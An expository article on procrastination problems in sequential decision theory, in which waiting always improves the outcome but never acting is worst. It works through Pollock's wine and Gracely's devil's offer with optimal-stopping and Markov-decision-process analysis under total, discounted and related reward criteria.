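# Procrastination Problems: When Waiting Always Improves the Outcome, and What Each Optimality Criterion Recommends

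## What is a problem in which waiting always pays?

A procrastination problem is a decision problem without a deadline in which an agent can act now or wait. Acting one period later always gives a better outcome, but never acting gives the worst one. No date is therefore the best time to act, and an agent who always waits for a better date gets the worst outcome. Such problems belong to the theory of sequential decisions, the part of decision theory that studies how an agent should make a series of choices over time.

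Two philosophical puzzles from the 1980s show the difficulty in a simple form. John L. Pollock published one of them in the journal *Noûs* in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints it. A good bottle of wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter wine improves for ever. Pollock asks when to drink it. This year is too early, because the wine will be better next year, and next year will be too early for the same reason. A drinker who lives for ever and follows this reasoning never opens the bottle, and so gets nothing from it. The puzzle doesn't specify whether the wine approaches a perfect taste or improves without limit, and the two cases need separate treatment.

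Edward J. Gracely published the puzzle of the devil's offer in the journal *Analysis* in 1988. In Futility Closet's retelling, *The Devil's Game*, a Ms. C has died and gone to Hell, where the devil lets her gamble once for her release, on a day of her choosing. Her probability of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, 3/4 the day after that, and in general n/(n+1) on day n. If she wins, she goes to Heaven, and if she loses, she stays in Hell for ever. After a year her chance is 365/366, about 0.99727, and waiting one more day would add only about 0.000007. But the prize is infinite joy, so even that small increase in probability is worth an infinite amount, while one more day of torment is only finitely bad. So she should wait another day, and the same argument will apply tomorrow. Gracely called waiting for ever "self-defeating", since the only reason to wait was to improve her chances of leaving.

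The weak step is multiplying by infinity. Half of an infinite joy is as infinite as two thirds of it, so Ms. C's expected joy is the same whether she plays today or tomorrow. With a finite prize, waiting does increase her expected joy, but by less each day, so the daily torment eventually outweighs the gain and she has an ordinary reason to stop waiting. The puzzle remains without the infinite prize if one ignores the torment and considers only the chance of Heaven, because each day of waiting raises that chance and a higher chance is better.

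### What the two puzzles share

In both stories, every finite delay is worse than some longer delay, and never acting is worst. No plan can therefore reach the supremum, which is the least upper bound of the values an agent can achieve. If the agent acts on some date, acting on some later date would have been better, and if she never acts, acting on any date would have been better. For Ms. C's chances the supremum is 1, because they get arbitrarily close to 1 and never exceed it, but her chance does not equal 1 on any day.

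Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) call the general pattern "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. An infinite sequence of choices, each of which plausible principles seem to approve, converges to a choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities in the sequence. In the devil's offer, the sequence is "play on day 1", "play on day 2" and so on. The plan to play on day *n* matches the plan never to play for the first *n* − 1 days, so the plans converge on never playing as *n* grows. Their chances of success approach 1, but never playing has no chance of success.

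The mathematical theory of optimal stopping, which studies when to take a given action, allows for this jump in its basic definitions. In the textbook chapter *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a stopping problem has a reward for stopping at each stage and a separate reward for never stopping. In one of the chapter's examples, a player watches tosses of a fair coin and, on stopping, receives the proportion of heads so far. A player who never stops receives 1/2, the number to which that proportion converges, so there is no jump. Ms. C's rewards rise towards 1, but her reward for never stopping is 0. If that reward were 1, never stopping would be her best plan.

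The same chapter describes a house-seller who knows that a better offer will eventually come but pays a fixed cost to see each one. The seller has to judge whether the better offer is worth the cost of waiting for it. A procrastination problem has no such tradeoff, because the improvement from waiting always more than makes up for any loss from the delay.

This also distinguishes it from everyday procrastination, which means putting something off while knowing that delay makes matters worse. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) contains a typical case. A student has an exam in two days and can start studying today, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days and never study. Each day of play brings some pleasure, but the student also cares about scoring well relative to the rest of the class. There are three plans and a fixed end, so once the student has put a value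 on each plan, at least one of them is best. The student's psychology still needs explaining, and the paper tries to explain it by regret over opportunities that have already gone. Ms. C, by contrast, has neither a deadline nor a weak will. Each day's delay does improve her chance, so she is right each day that waiting one more day is better, and as a result she stays in Hell.

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

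*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) defines most of the terms that these problems require. Time is divided into periods. At the start of each period, the agent observes the state, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number (negative for a loss). The state and the action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. For the wine, a period might be a year, and the state would be the bottle's age, or "empty" once the wine is gone. The actions are to drink the wine or keep it, and the reward is the pleasure of drinking it, or 0 for each year it is kept. A model of this kind is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the past affects rewards and later states only through the present state.

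A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. "Drink in year 10" is not a policy, because it doesn't specify what the agent does if the bottle is still full in year 11. A policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and it may involve chance, such as tossing a coin each year to decide whether to drink. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state, not on the date or on what happened before.

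In problems with no final period, Puterman and Chan let rewards depend on states and actions but not separately on the date, so anything that changes over time has to be part of the state. If the devil's offer had only the states "still waiting" and "has played", playing would have the same chance of success on day 50 as on day 1, and the offer would not improve. The problem therefore needs a separate state for each day of waiting. No two of these states can be merged, because each has a different chance of success, so the problem has infinitely many states.

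Because the state contains the date, "play on day 50" becomes a stationary policy. The rule "wait in states 1 to 49, play in state 50 and in every later one" looks only at the current state. A more serious effect comes from having infinitely many states. With finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy is always optimal for long-run average reward, but with infinitely many states there may be no optimal policy of any kind, and even if one exists, it need not be stationary. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, constructed a problem with infinitely many states in which a nonstationary rule is optimal and does better than every stationary one.

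A policy is optimal under a criterion, meaning a method of comparing streams of rewards, if it is at least as good as every other policy under that criterion. Some criteria leave certain pairs of policies unranked, so there is also a weaker notion. A policy is maximal if no other policy is better, though it may be incomparable with some. Suppose one policy yields rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the policy with the higher total changes every period. A criterion that ranks one policy above another only when its total gets ahead and stays ahead cannot rank these two. If they are the only policies available, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

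A near-optimal policy is one whose value lies within a chosen margin ε of the supremum. If Ms. C cares only about her chance of winning and sets ε at 0.01, playing on day 99 or any later day is near-optimal. With a margin of 0.001, the earliest near-optimal day is day 999. She can find such a day for any positive margin, but not for a margin of zero.

### Four running examples

The bounded cash-out is the devil's offer without the story. Acting in period n gives a one-time reward of n/(n+1) and ends the problem, while waiting gives 0. The reward is certain, and the agent suffers no torment while waiting.

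| Act in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Gain from waiting one more period | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 | 1/30 | 1/42 | |

Waiting one more period after period n increases the payment by 1/((n+1)(n+2)). This gain shrinks quickly but stays above zero, and all the gains after period n add up to just 1/(n+1). An agent who has waited until period 99 can therefore gain less than 0.01 by waiting longer, but loses 0.99 if it never acts.

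In the unbounded cash-out, the payment has no upper limit. Acting in period n pays n once and ends the problem, while waiting pays 0. In a variant, acting in period n pays g to the power n, where g is a fixed number above 1; the table uses g = 2.

| Act in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Single payment in the variant, 2 to the power n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 0 |

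In the plain version, waiting one more period adds 1 to the payment, which doubles it in period 1 but raises it by only one per cent in period 100. In the variant, the proportional gain from waiting never falls, and with g = 2 the payment doubles every period.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell a story with nearly the same structure, and they list the wine and the devil's offer as related cases. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell, after which he returns to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts again, and the same thing happens every evening. If he stops after n deals, he has n days of Hell and 2n days of Heaven, a surplus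 of n good days. If he accepts every deal, he spends eternity in Hell. The agent in the cash-out suffers nothing while waiting, and so merely ends up with nothing, whereas the man in Purgatory can end up worse off than if God had never made him an offer.

Payments without a ceiling also fall outside much of the standard theory. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* assumes from the start that a variable with a finite expectation bounds the rewards from above, so that all the expected values are defined. Only the bounded cash-out meets this condition.

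The permanent-income problem uses the same fractions as the bounded cash-out but pays them forever. Accepting in period n pays n/(n+1) in that period and every later one, while waiting pays 0. The agent can accept only once, so it cannot switch to a larger fraction later. Since each choice now leads to a stream of rewards, the table shows the reward in each of the first five periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
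|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept in period 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accept in period 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Accept in period 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Never accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who accepts in period 2 instead of period 1 gives up 1/2 in period 1 and gains 1/6 in every period after that. After four periods both agents have received 2 in all, and from the fifth period onwards the one who waited is ahead. Waiting is therefore better in the sense that it brings a permanent gain in return for a single loss. Whether it is better all things considered depends on how one weighs early rewards against late ones, which the table does not specify. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, a set of lecture slides, poses almost the same problem, with an income of 1 − 1/i for an agent who accepts at stage i, so that the first offer is worth nothing.

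In the collect-or-upgrade problem, from the same slides, the agent can act more than once. It starts at level 1. In each period at level k, it can either collect 1 − 1/k and stay at that level, or collect 0 and move up to level k+1.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and stay | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Upgrade to the next level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has collected at level 2 for ten periods can still move up in the eleventh. Two agents in period 11 may therefore be at different levels, so the state is now the level and no longer the date. Under a stationary policy, the agent either upgrades forever or collects forever at the first level where it collects. If it collects at level k, its income is 1 − 1/k in each period from period k onwards, as in the permanent-income problem but with the fractions shifted by one step.

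A nonstationary policy can keep upgrading while still collecting rewards. For example, it can collect once at level 1, twice at level 2, three times at level 3 and so on, which yields 0, then 0 for the upgrade, then 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on. Upgrading for ever yields 0 in every period and is again the worst an agent can do, though here it ties with staying at level 1 for ever.

Any one of these problems would illustrate the puzzle, but a conclusion drawn from one alone could depend on an accident of its payoffs. The two cash-outs differ only in whether the payment has a ceiling. The bounded cash-out and the permanent-income problem offer the same fractions on the same dates, but the agent receives the fraction once in the first and for ever in the second. This matters for a long-run average, because the effect of any single payment on it shrinks towards zero. Apart from a shift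 in the fractions, the permanent-income problem and collect-or-upgrade differ in whether the agent makes one irrevocable choice or can collect and move on as often as it likes. These small differences make it easy to find the cause when a criterion treats two neighbouring problems differently.

Four criteria for comparing streams of rewards recur in the literature, and Puterman and Chan define all of them except overtaking. Total reward is the sum of everything the agent ever receives, regardless of when it arrives. Discounted reward is the same sum after each reward is reduced by a fixed proportion for every period before it arrives. Average reward is the agent's long-run reward per period. Under overtaking, one policy is better than another if its running total stays ahead by a fixed margin from some date on.

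## What does adding up all rewards recommend?

The simplest way to judge an endless stream of rewards is to add it up. The total-reward criterion defines the value of a policy as the limit of its running total, or of its expected running total if chance is involved, as the number of periods grows. This limit may not exist. For example, the stream 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which never settle. In the four running examples, however, no reward is negative, so the running total never falls and either approaches a finite number or grows without bound.

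David Blackwell studied problems with this property in 1967. Dynamic programming solves a sequential decision problem by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Blackwell called the case without negative rewards "positive". Peerzada (2024) restates the results of Blackwell's paper, *Positive Dynamic Programming*, in a critique with the same title.

### Totals in the four examples

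In the bounded cash-out, the total is the single payment, so the supremum is 1 and no policy reaches it. Randomizing the date doesn't help, because the expected total is then an average of numbers below 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin every period and acts on the first head expects about 0.61, less than the 2/3 it would get by acting in period 2. Never acting gives a total of 0. The total-reward criterion therefore correctly ranks never acting last, but it has no optimal policy to recommend.

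In the unbounded cash-out, acting in period n gives a total of n, so the supremum is infinite and every fixed date falls short of it. But an agent that chooses its date at random can have an infinite expected total. In the variant that pays 2 to the power n, the same coin-tossing agent acts in period n with probability 1/2 to the power n, so each possible date contributes 1 to its expected total, and the infinitely many dates add up to infinity. (This is the St Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff.) In the plain version, the agent can get the same result by acting in period 2 with probability 1/2, in period 4 with probability 1/4, in period 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

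These randomised policies reach the supremum, so they count as optimal, but this is a poor sort of optimum because whatever date the coin picks, the payment is finite and a later date would have paid more. Waiting until period 100 to toss the coin for the first time also gives an infinite expectation, so the criterion ranks that policy equally with one that starts tossing earlier. Much of the theory excludes such cases from the start. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, assumes that the expected sum of all rewards, ignoring their signs, is finite under every policy, including randomised ones. This assumption holds for the bounded cash-out but not for the unbounded one.

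In the permanent-income problem, adding up all rewards makes every acceptance date optimal. An income of 1/2 from period 1 onwards adds up to infinity, and so does an income of almost 1 that starts in period one billion. The criterion rules out only the policy of never accepting, which totals 0.

In the collect-or-upgrade problem, the ties include some very wasteful policies. Suppose one agent moves up to level 2 and stays there, collecting 1/2 in every period from the second onwards. Another upgrades in every period except periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it collects. After a million periods, the first agent has about 500,000, while the second has collected six times for a total of less than 6. Yet both running totals grow without bound, so both policies have the same infinite value. Overtaking separates the two agents because it compares the running totals themselves, not only their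 limits.

### The optimality equation and its trap

The bounded cash-out is the most instructive of the four, because all its totals are finite and the difficulty can't be blamed on infinite sums. Let V(n) be the supremum of the totals that an agent can still obtain if it has reached period n without acting. The agent can act as late as it likes, so V(n) = 1 for every n. These values satisfy an equation that links each period to the next:

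V(n) = max{ n/(n+1), V(n+1) }

This is the optimality equation, or Bellman equation. The first term in the brackets is the payment for acting now. The second is the value of waiting, which is a reward of 0 in this period plus the best total available from the next period on.

Setting V = 1 everywhere solves the equation, since the larger of n/(n+1) and 1 is 1. So does setting V to 2 or any other constant above 1, because the equation only requires each period's value to agree with the next one's. It doesn't require the agent to ever receive the money. No solution lies below 1, because the equation makes V(n) at least as large as every later value, and each of those is at least as large as the payment in its own period. V(n) is therefore at least as large as every later payment, and these come arbitrarily close to 1.

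Blackwell's theorem, as Peerzada restates it, identifies the true value as the smallest nonnegative solution. It also gives a way to compute that value by starting with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly substituting the latest result into the right-hand side. For V(1) this yields 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which converges to 1.

So the equation gives the right value, but a problem arises when the agent uses it to choose actions. The natural rule is to take, in every state, an action that attains the maximum. In period 1, acting gives a reward of 1/2 and waiting preserves a value of 1, so the agent waits. In period 2 the comparison is between 2/3 and 1, and in period 1,000 it is between 1,000/1,001 and 1. Waiting is the only maximizing action in every period, so an agent that follows this rule always waits and receives a total reward of 0.

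The agent never collects the reward that makes waiting look better in each comparison. V(n+1) measures what the agent could get by choosing well from period n+1 on, but the same recipe will make it wait again in that period and in every later one. Each comparison is still correct about what the agent could get, because after waiting in period n it can still get as close to 1 as it likes.

A better test uses the value that the policy achieves. *Noncontractive Models*, a textbook chapter on dynamic programming, states the relevant theorem in terms of costs. For nonnegative rewards, the theorem is that a stationary policy is optimal if and only if the agent cannot do better by changing the current period's action and then returning to the policy. Always waiting has a value of 0 from every period, so the test compares n/(n+1) with 0, and the policy fails immediately.

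Every other deterministic stationary policy in the bounded cash-out fails too. If a policy prescribes acting in infinitely many periods, an agent in one of those periods would do better to wait for the next one. If it prescribes acting in only finitely many, an agent still waiting after the last of them will get nothing and would do better to act. This is the right result, because no optimal policy exists. The chapter warns that a problem can have no optimal policy even when every state has a maximizing action.

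### Two conditions for an optimal policy

Hordijk adapts two conditions from a book on gambling by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, and a policy is optimal exactly when it meets both. A policy is *conserving* if every action it takes preserves the value still attainable, meaning that the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state equals the value of the present state. A policy is *equalizing* if the expected value of the agent's state shrinks to zero over time, so that no value is left uncollected.

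Simple bookkeeping shows why an optimal policy needs both. The agent starts with an attainable value of V(1). In every period, part of this value may turn into reward, part may disappear because the agent's action gives it up, and the rest carries over to the next period. After any number of periods, then:

rewards so far = V(1) − value given up so far − value still attainable

When rewards are nonnegative, neither subtracted amount can be negative, so the total reward equals V(1) only if the agent never gives up any value and the value still attainable shrinks to zero. In the bounded cash-out, acting in period n gives up 1 − n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1) and ends the problem, so nothing remains to collect.

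| Policy | Value given up | Value never collected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in period 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Act in period 9 | 1/10 | 0 | 9/10 |
| Act in period 99 | 1/100 | 0 | 99/100 |
| Never act | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1. Acting later reduces the value given up, but never to zero. Only endless waiting is conserving. It is not equalizing, because even after a million periods the agent has received nothing and still has a value of 1 ahead of it.

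The payments in Blackwell's own example are uncertain. As Peerzada describes it, an agent at stage n can take 2^n − 1 or gamble. The gamble moves it to stage n+1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the problem with nothing. An agent at stage 1 gets 1 if it takes the money immediately. Its expected payment is 1.5 if it plans to gamble once first, and 1.75 if it plans to gamble twice. Each further planned gamble halves the gap between the expected payment and the supremum of 2. An agent who always gambles is certain to lose eventually and gets 0.

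In this example, no stationary policy comes within less than 1 of the supremum from every starting stage. The supremum at stage n is 2^n, and taking the money always yields exactly 1 less. A stationary policy that takes the money at stage 10, for example, is 1 short for an agent who starts there, and a policy that never takes it is worth 0 everywhere. To do better, the agent has to remember where it started, so that it can gamble a few times before it stops. In the bounded cash-out, by contrast, the stationary rule "wait before period 99 and act in any period from then on" comes within 0.01 of the supremum from every period.

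A procrastination problem can have finitely many states if the agent has infinitely many actions to choose from. Hordijk proves that a problem with finitely many states and finitely many actions in each always has a stationary optimal policy, provided expected totals are finite in the sense he assumes. He then gives a procrastination problem with three states and infinitely many actions. In state 1 the agent earns nothing and chooses two probabilities: *a*, the chance of moving to a state that pays 1 once, and *b*, the chance of moving to a state that pays 2 once. If it moves to neither, it stays in state 1 and chooses again. The only restrictions are that *a* and *b* add up to at most 1 and that *b* is at most the square root of *a*.

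With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the agent leaves state 1 with probability 0.11 in each period, and its expected total is 0.21/0.11, or about 1.91. With *a* = 0.0001 and *b* = 0.01, it leaves with probability of about 0.01 per period and expects about 1.99. The smaller it makes its chance of leaving in this way, the better its odds of getting the larger prize. The supremum of the expected total is 2. The agent can rule out the smaller prize only by setting *a* to zero, but then *b* must also be zero, and it stays in state 1 for ever with nothing. Staying is again the only conserving choice, since any other gives up an amount *a* of attainable value. Here the offer is the same every period, and the agent procrastinates by making its own departure less likely.

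### What is never stopping worth?

So far, never acting has been worth 0 because a stream of zeros adds up to zero. Optimal stopping theory leaves this value to whoever sets up the problem. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* assigns minus infinity to never selling a house, because the seller would keep paying to see offers for ever. A later chapter, *Applications. Markov Models*, assigns 0 to never exercising a stock option, which lets its owner buy a stock at a fixed price and resell it at the market price. Here, continuing for ever is not always a mistake. If the stock tends to fall, the owner's best rule may well lead to never exercising the option, because there is no reason to exercise it while the stock is worth less than the fixed price.

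The chapter relies on two conditions that together guarantee an optimal rule. The rewards must have an upper bound with a finite expectation, and the reward for never stopping must be at least as high as the level that the rewards for stopping approach in the long run. The bounded cash-out meets the first condition but not the second. Raising the reward for never acting to 0.9 would not help, because never acting would only match acting in period 9 and would still be worse than acting in period 10. An optimal policy would exist only if the reward for never acting were at least 1.

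Some treatments avoid the question by allowing only rules that stop with probability 1. In the bounded cash-out, this removes the worst policy but leaves no best one. Others let the agent continue forever and define the reward for never stopping as the upper limit of the rewards for stopping, which is 1 in this problem. Always waiting is then optimal. This definition is mathematically convenient, and it suits the coin-tossing game, whose rewards do not jump at infinity. It doesn't suit the EverBetter wine, because if the wine's taste approaches perfection, a drinker who never opens the bottle is assigned the reward for drinking a perfect wine.

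### A chore that gets cheaper

Replacing the reward with a cost can turn endless delay from the worst policy into the best. Suppose a chore costs 1/n if the agent does it in period n, and nothing if the agent never does it. Waiting another period always improves the outcome, as in the cash-out. But here endless delay costs less than doing the chore in any period, so the agent can achieve the optimum by never doing it.

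The optimality equation now has a minimum instead of a maximum. If C(n) is the lowest cost still attainable in period n, then C(n) = min{ 1/n, C(n+1) }, and C = 0 everywhere. As in the cash-out, the equation selects waiting in every period, but here waiting forever is optimal. It is conserving, and it is also equalizing because the value still attainable is 0 in every period.

According to *Noncontractive Models*, this holds for nonnegative costs in general: a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it takes a minimizing action in every state. If costs are treated as negative rewards, the total reward still attainable is never above zero, so an agent who delays cannot miss out on a gain. The rule that fails in the cash-out problem is therefore safe here.

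The test that worked for positive rewards, however, is unreliable for negative ones. Consider a chore that gives a reward of −1 whenever the agent does it. If the agent's policy is to do the chore immediately, waiting one period and then returning to the policy doesn't improve the total. The policy therefore passes the test, even though never doing the chore would give a total of 0. To find this improvement, the agent has to consider changing its action in every period at once. In his survey *Total Reward Criteria*, Feinberg writes that the differences between problems with positive and negative rewards are so large that for a long time it was unclear how even to formulate results covering both.

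Suppose we add a penalty of 10 for never doing the chore. The cost of doing it on each date is unchanged, so each date is still worse than the next. The agent can get its cost as close to 0 as it likes by waiting longer, but never doing the chore now costs 10, so no policy achieves a cost of 0 and no optimal policy exists. Even a tiny penalty removes the optimum. If the penalty is 0.001, doing the chore in period 1,001 costs slightly less than that, and period 1,002 is better still. The cost version of the conditions in *Applications. Markov Models* requires the cost of never stopping to be no higher than the level that the costs of stopping approach. Here that level is 0, so any positive penalty violates the condition.

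The agent would not incur this penalty in any period. At every date, an agent who will never do the chore has the same running total, 0, as one who will do it tomorrow. The limit of the never-stopping agent's running totals is therefore 0 however large the penalty is, so the problem has to include the penalty as a separate value for never stopping.

Suppose instead that the agent takes the penalty of 10 in instalments, losing 5 for leaving the chore undone in period 1, 2.5 for period 2, and half the previous amount in each later period. An agent that never does the chore still loses 10 in total. One that does it in period 1 loses only 1, while one that does it in period 2 loses 5.5, and one that does it any later also loses more than 5. With the same total penalty spread over actual periods, the problem has an optimal policy, which is to do the chore immediately.

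## When does discounting make the agent act?

The discounted criterion multiplies a reward in period n by β^(n−1), where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, a reward counts for 99 per cent of its size in period 2, about 37 per cent in period 101, and less than 0.005 per cent in period 1,001.

In the bounded cash-out, acting in period n is therefore worth β^(n−1) × n/(n+1). This value may rise at first as n grows, but it eventually falls towards 0, the value of never acting. Discounting thus removes the jump at infinity, so some period must be best.

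### The best period in each problem

Seen from period n, acting now pays n/(n+1), and acting one period later is worth β(n+1)/(n+2). Acting now is at least as good when

n/(n+1) ≥ β(n+1)/(n+2)

Because n(n+2) equals (n+1)² − 1, this simplifies to

(n+1)²(1 − β) ≥ 1

The left-hand side grows with n, so once waiting another period stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. The agent should therefore act in the first period that meets the condition. With β = 0.99, (n+1)² has to reach 100, which happens in period 9. Waiting one more period would raise the payment by 1/99 of its current size, just enough to make up for the 1 per cent lost to discounting, so acting in period 9 or period 10 gives the same value, about 0.83. With β = 0.9999, the agent should wait until period 99 or period 100, which both give a value of about 0.98.

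The permanent-income problem has the same best date as the bounded cash-out. An income of 1 in every period has a discounted value of 1/(1−β), or 100 when β = 0.99. Accepting in period n is therefore worth 100 times as much as acting in period n of the bounded cash-out, and multiplying every option's value by 100 doesn't change which option is best.

In the collect-or-upgrade problem, an agent at level k compares an income of 1 − 1/k from now on with an income of 1 − 1/(k+1) from the next period on. Collecting is at least as good when k²(1−β) ≥ 1, so with β = 0.99 the agent stops upgrading at level 10. It collects nothing before then, because if a higher level is worth moving to, collecting first only delays the higher income. It upgrades in periods 1 to 9 and then receives 0.9 in every period, for a discounted value of about 82.2. The permanent-income agent gets about 83.0 because it starts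 receiving 0.9 one period earlier, in period 9.

In the unbounded cash-out that pays n, the agent should act once n ≥ β(n+1), or equivalently n ≥ β/(1−β). With β = 0.99, that is period 99, again tied with the next period, and the payment of 99 has a discounted value of about 37. The payments grow without limit, but the proportional increase from one to the next eventually becomes too small to offset the discount.

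An agent that plans in period 1 to act in period 9 will still want to do so when period 9 arrives, because each further period of delay always costs the same proportion. (Hyperbolic discounting, under which that proportion depends on how far away the reward is, lacks this property.)

Discounting also removes the trap in the optimality equation, which now reads

V(n) = max{ n/(n+1), βV(n+1) }

Setting V = 1 everywhere no longer solves the optimality equation once it is discounted. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* prove, for problems with finitely many states and actions, that the discounted equation has exactly one bounded solution and that a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it takes a maximizing action in every state. Hordijk and Tijms (1971) point out in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* that even with countably many states, a discounted problem with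 finitely many actions in each state and bounded costs always has an optimal stationary rule. With β = 0.99, an agent that takes a maximizing action in every period of the bounded cash-out acts in period 9 or 10.

The solution must be bounded because V(n) = 1/β^(n−1) also solves the equation. An agent that believed this second solution would wait in every period, expecting an ever-growing value that it never receives. The notes describe similar "phantom solutions" in a problem where every cost is zero.

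### The devil's coin

Bertram (2003), in *Gambling with the devil*, posted a version of the devil's offer with different odds. On day N the devil tosses a fair coin N times, and one head is enough to free the prisoner. The chance of escape is 1/2 on the first day, 3/4 on the second, 7/8 on the third, and in general 1 − 0.5^N. Glen Whitman worked out when to play in *The Devil in the Details* (2003). If d is the daily discount factor, the prisoner should play on the first day N for which

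0.5^N < (1 − d)/(1 − 0.5d)

To see why, count each day in Hell as a loss of 1. Losing the gamble on day N means torment from that day on, a discounted loss of 1/(1−d), so playing has an expected loss of 0.5^N/(1−d). Waiting has an expected loss of 1 for today plus d × 0.5^(N+1)/(1−d) for tomorrow's gamble. Playing has the smaller expected loss exactly when Whitman's condition holds. If each day in Hell were a thousand times worse, both expected losses would be a thousand times larger and the agent would still play on the same date, which surprised Whitman.

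He says the agent acts on day 6 for a discount factor of 0.99, day 9 for 0.999 and day 13 for 0.9999. For 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.505, or about 0.0198. The chance of losing is 0.0313 on day 5, which is too high, and 0.0156 on day 6, which is low enough.

Although the calculation includes the torment of waiting, it is the permanent-income problem with different fractions. Escape brings relief on that day and every later one, and playing on day N secures this relief with probability 1 − 0.5^N. With Gracely's original odds of n/(n+1), the same reasoning implies that Ms. C should play on day 9 if the discount factor is 0.99 and on day 99 if it is 0.9999.

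| Discount factor | Bounded cash-out and permanent income | Collect-or-upgrade | Unbounded cash-out paying n | Devil's coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | period 9 | level 10 | period 99 | day 6 |
| 0.999 | period 31 | level 32 | period 999 | day 9 |
| 0.9999 | period 99 | level 100 | period 9,999 | day 13 |

The last column grows slowly because the chance of losing halves every day, so further waiting soon gains the agent little. When 1 − β falls to a hundredth of its value, the agent waits about ten times as long in the bounded cash-out and about a hundred times as long in the unbounded one. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, happiness a year away counts for less than 3 per cent of happiness today, while at 0.9999 it still counts for about 96 per cent.

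Without discounting, Whitman's condition never holds, but he denies that the prisoner should therefore stay in Hell for ever. Every plan leaves some chance of endless torment, so the expected number of days of torment is always infinite, and Whitman concludes that the prisoner is indifferent between the plans. This conclusion depends on counting days of torment. If we count days of relief instead, never playing is the worst plan, as it was in the permanent-income problem. The two ways of counting differ by a constant amount per day. That constant can change the ranking of plans when we add up undiscounted rewards, but with discounting it shifts every plan's value equally and so doesn't affect the ranking.

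### When the payoff outruns the discount

Discounting does not always give the agent a best date to act. In the variant of the unbounded cash-out that pays g^n in period n, acting in period n has a discounted value of g × (βg)^(n−1). If βg is below 1, the agent should act immediately. If it equals 1, all dates are equally good. If it is above 1, each date is worse than the next, and the discounted value grows without limit as n increases. For example, with β = 0.99, the agent should immediately take a payment that grows by 1 per cent per period, because 0.99 × 1.01 is slightly below 1. If the payment grows by 2 per cent, no date is best.

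A randomised policy can still reach the infinite supremum in the last case, just as coin-tossing did without discounting. Hordijk and Tijms found that randomising also works in an earlier counterexample by Derman, which was meant to show that a discounted problem may have no optimal rule. A rule that acts with probability 1/(2+t) at time t has an expected cost of minus infinity there, so it counts as optimal. The example proved only that there may be no optimal rule that is both stationary and deterministic.

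Hordijk and Tijms therefore built a problem whose best attainable value is finite. Its states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each state i has a partner state i′ where nothing further happens. In state i the agent can move to state i+1 and receive nothing, or move to i′ and receive (1 − 1/i) divided by α^i, where α is the discount factor. (The paper writes the payment as a negative cost.) The table shows the case α = 1/2 for an agent that starts in state 1, where a payment is not discounted.

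| Collect in state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0 | 2 | 5.33 | 12 | 25.6 | 0 |
| Discount | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Discounted value | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

The payments grow just fast enough to cancel the discount, so the discounted payment in state i is 2 × (1 − 1/i). The supremum is 2, but no state reaches it. Randomizing does not help, as in the bounded cash-out, so no optimal rule of any kind exists.

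The running example needs the same change. If acting in period n pays n/(n+1) divided by β^(n−1), the discounted value is n/(n+1), so the agent faces the same bounded cash-out problem as it did without discounting. With β = 0.99, the payments are 0.5 in period 1, about 2.7 in period 100 and about 22,900 in period 1,000. The phantom solution V(n) = 1/β^(n−1) is now the true value, since the agent can get as close to it as it likes.

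The example works only if the payments exactly match the discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.98 who faced payments designed for 0.99 would face the same problem as in the ordinary bounded cash-out with a factor of 0.98/0.99, and would act in period 9.

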